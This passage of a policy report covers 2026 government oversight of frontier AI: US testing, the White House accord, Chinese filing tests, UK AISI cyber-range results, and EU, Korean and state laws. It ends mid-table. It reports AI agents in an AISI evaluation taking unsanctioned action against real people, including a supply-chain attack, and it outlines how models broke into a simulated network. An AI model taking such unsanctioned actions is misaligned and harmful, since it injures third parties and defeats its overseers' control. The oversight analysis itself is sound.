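The critics focus on the government's leverage over AI companies. Days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his export-control letter to Anthropic, Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. In October, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process depends on government pressure and on laboratories probably judging that resisting would hurt them more than complying. All three can point to the summer's events: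 the Fable shutdown, the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, and the warning by BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, that his agency had tools to use on companies that ignored the order's process.

A threat like this doesn't have to be very credible to work. Suppose a government review would delay a launch by only five days, because most of the 30-day review overlaps with the company's own testing, while a shutdown like Fable's would last 19 days. A developer should then volunteer if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than about 26 percentage points (5 ÷ 19). The real threshold is probably much lower, because a sudden shutdown, unlike a late launch, also breaks customers' products.

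The critics rely on Lutnick's letter and the request to OpenAI, but both came before the framework was finished. They show how the administration behaved without an agreed process, which the framework was partly meant to provide. Since August, no developer has publicly complained of being threatened for staying out. The legal basis for Lutnick's letter was also weak, so a developer with enough money and patience might well defeat a second such letter in court.

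"Licensing" therefore seems too strong a word, since there is no known case of officials using the framework to block a model. But "voluntary" overstates how free a developer is to decline if it sells to the government and remembers what happened in June. The best evidence that participation is voluntary would be a large developer that declined, released its model and faced no consequences. As long as the participants are secret, the public would not know if this had already happened.

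### Does the framework need to be secret?

Semafor's technology column makes two arguments for secrecy. One is that the government would want to keep the tests private anyway, because they give it early knowledge of what new models can do, which could be valuable for offensive hacking as well as defence. If the NSA learns in September that a new model can break a widely used type of firewall, publishing that result would help attackers before anyone had a patch.

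The argument is convincing for test tasks and results. Publishing the tasks would also let a developer train a model on them, making its score meaningless. But neither reason for secrecy applies to the length of a review, the criteria for trusted partners or the appeal process.

De Mooy points out that for decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that brought a product under export controls, while keeping its own assessments classified. She wants a similar arrangement for AI. Hacking ability is harder to express as a number than key length, but officials could publish an example of what qualifies, such as completing a simulated attack on a corporate network without help, as Mythos did in the British test. Developers could then run a similar exercise and make a good guess about whether their models qualify.

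The column also argues that the tests are too immature for secrecy to matter much. It responds to critics who fear that the government is hiding the ball by saying "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It compares today's AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and engineering.

Evaluators agree that safety testing is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very hard to make test results informative about anything outside the test setting, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate, called the situation "a mess" and said that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system, and then to several systems working together.

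But this is a reason to publish more. Readers could find the weak points in the methods that the American and British institutes published in 2024, but nobody outside the government can do that with the NSA's tests. The government's civilian tests have become less visible as well. Soon after Trump signed the order, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

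### Proposed repairs

Two sets of proposals would keep the testing but limit the discretion of the officials who run it. De Mooy's proposals mostly concern procedure, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on who conducts assessments and who gets early access.

| Problem | Proposed repair | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A developer can't predict whether its model is covered | Publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, and a public screen based on compute or capability | De Mooy |
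| Nobody outside knows when the 30 days start or what could extend them | Set a maximum period, after which the developer may release unless officials cite a legal power and give their reasons | De Mooy |
| A developer can't contest a decision | Give written reasons, a way out of any restriction, and an appeal to another authority | De Mooy |
| The public learns nothing | Publish yearly figures on models, review times and outcomes, and announce any restriction promptly | De Mooy |
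| The NSA both sets the standard and applies it | Bring in federally funded research centres as independent assessors | Federation of American Scientists |
| There are no criteria for trusted partners | Have NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does | Federation of American Scientists |

In law, a developer in a voluntary programme can already release its model on the second day of a review. A default to release on the thirtieth day would add something only because developers feel they must wait for approval, so adopting it would partly concede the critics' point. It would still be worth having, because developers could plan a launch date and officials who wanted more time would have to name a law that gave it to them.

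De Mooy would also limit a review to five possible results, each requiring a written explanation: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. OpenAI had no such list while officials were examining GPT-5.6.

The research centres in the federation's proposal are institutions that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and staff who know the subject, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

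The proposal would make the assessors independent of AI companies, but less so of the NSA, because the Defense Department would choose them and the NSA is part of that department. The federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the testing agencies as an advantage, and they would help the work start quickly. But a centre that depends on the department for its budget may be slower to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. Including some outside reviewers with clearances but no defence contracts would help.

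Publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners may be the most urgent fix, because early access is worth a lot of money. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that none of the criteria were public. A rule might admit any hospital network or electricity supplier above a certain size that meets stated security standards. A small utility could then apply without White House contacts, and officials would find it harder to exclude a company for political reasons.

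The easiest fix is to publish the yearly statistics. For example, a statement that the NSA had reviewed nine models in an average of 16 days each and asked for two delays would reveal no secrets about how any of the models behaves.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, Trump met technology executives at the White House. He and six of them signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which was voluntary, like the earlier testing framework, but public. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

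The signatories promised four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways.
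2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** It assesses whether these safeguards are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** It oversees the process, receives reports from the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

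The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they would carry them out whether or not they were required to.

The accord is just as unenforceable as the 2023 commitments, but it has more detail on who inside and outside a company should check the company's work.

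None of the four layers gives the government a role. The signatories did not promise to report anything to officials, though reporting facts is the least demanding step on the scale that ends with obtaining permission. An auditor who found that a model had broken into a bank would tell the company's board. The reported commitments also include no test result that would stop a release, and they do not require companies to publish audits.

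Several executives came to the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Alex Karp of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord covers a somewhat different set of companies from the government's own tests. Microsoft already had a testing agreement with CAISI, while Meta, which signed the accord, was not among the five developers with such agreements in June.

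### What an auditor can find out

The external auditor is the most promising part of the accord, since developers do most of their own testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and method, so a developer that dislikes a strict auditor can look for another.

Evaluators told NPR that they already have less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest with them. An evaluator depends on the developer for access to the model and may not be invited back after publishing a harsh report.

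Even a fully independent auditor would struggle to rule out rare failures. Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 tasks and it never tries to enter a system it shouldn't. By a standard rule of thumb, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000). If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 30,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's tasks resemble the customers' tasks, which Mallen doubts.

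An auditor can more reliably check whether the company does what it says it does, such as whether the monitoring runs on every deployment and whether anyone read the alarm it raised last month. Financial auditors ask questions like these, and answering them doesn't require a mature science of AI behaviour. But the auditor needs a written standard to check against, and the accord left that for later.

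### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Five days later, on 4 October, he announced a task force with the new term in its name.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the Super Intelligence Force. Its members also include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

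The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. If the 120 days began on the day of the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists these subjects and names Sacks and the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

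The most important task in the Force's reported charter is to examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past their safeguards. Such a requirement would be the first federal reporting mandate on frontier developers since Trump revoked Biden's. It would cover incidents that had already happened, whereas Biden's covered training runs that companies were still planning.

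For now it is only a question, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the group would look at existing law and at what Congress could do, according to El Cronista. He pointed to finance, where the Federal Reserve and his old agency worked out risk models with the industry. That comparison supports stronger oversight than he may want, because banks discuss their models with regulators knowing that those regulators can examine their books and punish them.

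Clayton's appointment also continues the shift of AI oversight towards the intelligence agencies. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. The NSA now runs the classified tests, and Clayton, who heads the intelligence community, leads the group that will recommend what to do about AI.

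The Force can make recommendations and co-ordinate agencies, but has no known power over companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, questioned whether it would produce real protections or good publicity. Their criticism would look weaker if the Force recommended a notification law and Trump sent one to Congress.

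### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

For two months the accord had no dates. On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, and the White House announced a timetable. CNA reported the terms:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
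| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The companies had 28 days to hire an auditor, which is very little time to choose one carefully. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators and may only need to name one, so meeting the deadline will not prove much about them. The contract's terms on what the auditor can see and whether it may publish would be more informative.

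The order of the steps is awkward. An auditor who starts work on 1 January may have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of the month. The board committees could meet at about the same time, when the controls have barely been used, so their first reviews may cover little more than plans. The White House also described the standards as "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own. A company that set low standards could then comply easily.

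The accord contains no penalties, and the Force has no stated role in enforcing it. If a signatory has no auditor by 31 December, Trump could criticise the company in public, since he has called the accord "morally binding". Officials could also use their other powers against the company, but that would raise the same objection as the testing framework did, that companies face pressure without published rules.

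Consumer protection law may be the nearest thing to a legal remedy. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is on the Force, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so over broken public promises about privacy. A company that announced an independent audit and never hired an auditor might be open to such a case. The Commission would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. A promise to "aim to" hold a board meeting would be much harder to enforce, because a company that missed the date could still say it had tried to meet it.

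## Executive measures in other countries

Most of the companies that signed the White House accord also sell AI models abroad, where some governments demand more of them than Trump has. On the scale that runs from reporting facts to obtaining permission, the main measures compare as follows:

| Government | Who acts | Highest demand on the developer | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Internet regulator and six other agencies | Obtain permission before offering a service to the public | Agency rules under existing statutes |
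| India, 1 to 15 March 2024 | IT ministry | Obtain permission before releasing an untested model | An advisory of doubtful legal force |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Give access for testing | Voluntary agreements |
| European Union | European Commission | Give access for testing, if the Commission requires it | The AI Act of 2024 |
| South Korea | Science ministry | Share results of risk assessments | The AI Basic Act, passed in 2024 |

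### China's filing system

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures took effect on 15 August, more than two months before Biden signed his order. Like Biden, the agencies relied on existing statutes, mainly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The measures were much less vulnerable to legal challenge than Biden's order, because Chinese courts cannot strike down an agency's rules.

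The duty to file applies to generative AI services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot open to the Chinese public. A company that uses a model only for research or internally does not have to file.

A company that wants to launch a chatbot first tests the model and writes a security assessment. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling training data and its user agreement. Local officials can test the model themselves before the filing goes to Beijing. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch.

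Companies in China need official permission, because they have to wait for officials to accept their filings. The Chinese system therefore includes all four demands. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. The algorithm filing grew out of rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022.

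The list grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later (*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, Cui, 2025). Another 446 joined in 2025, for a total of 748 (*China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, MLex, 2026). The CAC announced 48 more for January and February 2026 and 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868. Applications built on another company's filed model go through a lighter local registration, and about 530 had done so by the end of April.

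BIS thought that Biden's compute thresholds covered at most 15 companies. China's list is far longer because its filing requirement depends on whether a service is offered to the public, so a small company's homework helper can need a filing just as a frontier model does. But a developer could train a model with exceptional hacking skills and use it privately for months without filing anything. It could apparently also publish the weights for foreigners to download, since the measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China.

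### What the Chinese tests measure

Chinese companies test their models against a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, builds on a technical document from February 2024, and lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

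The company needs three banks of questions, which it must update at least once a month:

| What the test measures | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automated checking | 90% of answers |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
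| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Without these questions, a developer could pass the test by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

The rules also cover training data. A company must not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. The company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly.

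The 90% pass mark is less lenient than it looks because it applies to the model's output before any filter has removed bad answers. The more serious weakness is that it is an average over all the risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 about promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25, and a model that failed only those would score 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch this model either. If 20 of the 500 questions in that test concern terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered those but refused the rest would still have refused 96%. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this.

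Companies also write their own questions, and the standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to make a chatbot safer, but it makes a high score less informative, so thorough testing by local officials matters more. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so fast.

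The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or a model escaping human control. A cautious company could put weapons questions under "endangering national security", but the standard doesn't require it. The standard does instruct developers to audit their code and check their models for backdoors. These checks protect a model from attackers but don't measure how well the model could carry out attacks.

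A Chinese government-backed AI safety framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, discusses both the misuse of AI for weapons and loss of control over AI. But the framework is guidance, and the standard does not require passing a test on either subject. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 mentions AI for the first time and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision, which could support stricter tests later.

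Otherwise, changes since 2025 have mostly kept the emphasis on content. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, late that year the CAC was working on rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, and was pursuing companies that failed to label AI-generated material or used AI to impersonate public figures in live-stream sales.

Foreign governments have published more about the hacking capabilities of Chinese models than the Chinese filing tests would reveal. In July 2026 the British and American institutes released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

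### India's two-week permission rule

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology tried to require permission through an advisory, a much weaker instrument. On 1 March 2024 it told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. It also told them to label the model's output as possibly wrong and to report within 15 days on what they had done.

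Like the CAC, the ministry was worried about content. A general election was weeks away, and an answer from Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist had recently upset the government. In the advisory, the ministry told platforms not to let their AI tools threaten the integrity of the election.

Every language model is unreliable to some extent, so the advisory, read literally, covered all of them. It set no compute threshold and specified no test, application form or deadline for a decision. After start-ups and investors protested, the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that only large platforms would need permission, but the advisory did not limit the requirement to large platforms.

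The advisory's legal basis was also weak. The ministry cited the Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules made under it in 2021, which protect platforms from liability for what their users post if the platforms take certain precautions. Neither the Act nor the rules created a licence for AI models, and an advisory cannot create one. It is also unclear whether a company counts as a "platform" when its own model writes the text. The ministry warned of penalties, but these could only be for breaking the Act or the rules, which a company might do with or without permission for its model.

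On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labelling requirement. No court had to decide whether the first version was lawful. Government guidelines in November 2025 relied on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI law.

The Indian ministry's advisory asked a whole industry to apply for a permit that did not exist. As with Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, officials told companies to get permission and only later faced questions about their authority. The letter had a far more immediate effect because Lutnick could cite an export-control statute with criminal penalties and was addressing a single company that could not ignore him.

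### Britain's tester without powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers for access to test their models but has no statutory power to require it. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including the two it tested with its American counterpart in 2024.

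A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 is the best public example of what a government can learn this way. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range (a practice network for attacks) that simulates the computers of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design.

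AISI's earlier 32-step range, which Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished in three of ten attempts, was weakly defended and contained a route that AISI had planted. Zero Energy had no planted route and much stronger defences (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Its office, management and research systems were separate, administrators had to use a dedicated workstation, and security software monitored the machines for signs of attack.

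Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details. It had to take over the research division's Windows systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models got this objective and no other instructions. These were the results for three OpenAI models:

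| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per success | n/a | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of running the model | n/a | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models solved it by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

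GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network. If the runs were independent, AISI can be 95% confident that the model's success rate there is at least 78%, because a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The runs don't establish how well the model would do on other networks.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no human defenders were watching the network. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will next test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

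Because of the router error, the test provides little evidence about whether these models can break in from outside. The error matters less for judging what they could do after a careless employee had let them in. AISI regards the scores as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

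An outsider could not easily have produced this evidence, because someone probing the public product would have run into the safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 November, before OpenAI released it. AISI's results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's threshold for the most serious hacking ability.

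But AISI had no power to delay the launch, which came a few days after the tests ended. It published its findings about two weeks after the launch, along with NCSC advice to fix software flaws within hours rather than days and to disconnect systems that don't need to be online. The warning may be most useful as preparation for open-weight models with similar hacking skills, which Haigh expects during 2027.

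The test also shows how hard it is for a government to keep up with AI models. The range took five months to build, while the 12 runs that solved it cost roughly $2,000 in total. AISI needs a steady supply of harder tests, so specialist staff are a bigger constraint than computing power.

Relying on agreements also leaves AISI's access to models uncertain. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer consents, and it briefly lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 because of a decision in Washington. AISI has also struggled to control the models it tests. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A later post identified the model as Mythos 5 and described a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. Governments that demand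 access to dangerous models therefore need secure places to run them. AISI announced security changes on 1 October and ran Zero Energy with no internet connection.

### A British bill and the Manchester Compact

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, its government had not introduced a bill to do so. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

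Burnham set out those principles on 30 November, three days after the Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption that turned out to come from a cyberattack. He told a committee of MPs that the attackers appeared to have used AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gives its four proposed guardrails:

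- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on incidents would require developers to report facts, and the one on independent experts implies some access to models or company records. Burnham did not propose that developers get permission before release. A compact between governments would not bind developers until each country passed a law or used existing powers, so Britain would probably still need the bill. The advantage of waiting for an agreement is that developers facing similar rules everywhere have less reason to launch first in the most lenient country. But waiting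 also lets any reluctant G20 member delay British regulation.

The UK government plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is aimed at the likely victims of cyberattacks. Health, energy and water services, data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would not require AI developers to let AISI test their models.

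For now, British officials are asking developers to cooperate rather than requiring it. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and "not to wait to be compelled", as quoted in CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a condition would give AISI much of the leverage it lacks, though a developer could respond by launching elsewhere first.

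### Where a legislature acted first

In the European Union and South Korea, executive bodies enforce duties that legislatures have written into law, so officials there don't have to rely on statutes about other subjects for the power to require AI testing.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The count is cumulative, so it adds several training runs together, which Biden's order left unclear. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

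These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the duties up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, whereas the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act for refusing to report is $10,000.

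The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. These powers go further than Biden's order or AISI's agreements, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval before launch. The Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold and designate dangerous models that fall below it, so the Commission can respond without a new law if training methods keep improving.

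South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The National Assembly left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ total operations and adds conditions on how advanced the model is and how much harm it could do. Developers of models above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the Act's first year.

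A threshold set by law can still be a poor one. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so South Korea's safety duties do not apply to them. Many of these models are probably above the EU's lower threshold, although Anthropic has not published the training compute for each one.

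## Bills and state laws that would replace or extend executive action

U.S. states have legislated on frontier models faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, while members of Congress have proposed several bills that would extend such rules nationwide, override the state versions, or do both.

### What a statute adds

A statute would settle most of the arguments about legal authority. Biden had to fit his reporting requirement into a 1950 law on industrial production, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic stretched export law even further. If Congress required developers to report, the government would be acting in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power, and developers would have to rely mainly on constitutional objections, such as free speech.

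Congress can also set penalties that a large company would notice, unlike the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for reporting a serious incident late. A developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

An executive order can only redirect money that Congress has already provided. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than normal civil service rates, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

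A statute can entitle a company to notice, written reasons and a hearing before officials restrict its product. Anthropic got none of these in June 2026. An agency could offer these protections voluntarily, but it could also withdraw them.

Finally, a law normally outlasts the President who signs it. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with one signature, but repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers. A President can still decline to enforce a law he dislikes, just as the Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The FRONTIER Act would partly remedy this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive the federal reports and sue developers for the federal penalties.

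### What executive action does better

The usual argument for acting without Congress is that it is faster, and the record supports this. The Commerce Department sent its survey to developers 88 days after Biden signed his order, and Lutnick's letter took effect on the evening it arrived. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on 4 June 2026. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

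A statute can also take a long time to start working. If the President signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their safety plans.

The executive branch's classified knowledge is a reason for Congress to leave the details to officials, but not to do without a statute. The NSA can set a secret threshold for hacking ability, which Congress can't sensibly print in a public law. A statute can still tell an agency to run secret tests, as one Senate bill would.

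The best argument for executive action over legislation is that officials can correct mistakes more easily. Biden let Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo change his compute threshold without a new order. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but would only let the Commerce Department raise it. The department could not lower it to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which fell below that number. This looks like a serious mistake, though one the sponsors could easily fix.

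Congress can avoid the problem by delegating more. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have the Commerce Department set thresholds based on what models can do. But developers would have to wait for the department's rules to learn whether the law applied to them, and a hostile administration could set the thresholds so high that they covered nobody.

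### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

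Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury. They have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but stricter in places. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million.

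Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes as the bill's main distinguishing feature. Neither California nor New York gives officials the power to test a model or stop its release.

Much of this draws on Biden's order. The order's compute threshold applied to models trained with more than "10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", and California lawmakers used the same number and wording. They also addressed dangers named in the order: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. Trump revoked the order, but its threshold is now law in California, where many of the leading developers are based.

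California counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, which Biden's order had left unclear. It also makes developers publish much of their safety information, whereas their reports to Biden's Commerce Department were confidential.

### The federal proposals compared

Obernolte and Trahan put the safety provisions of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, with changes. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). These two bills, Moran's bill and the original draft differ a lot:

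| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
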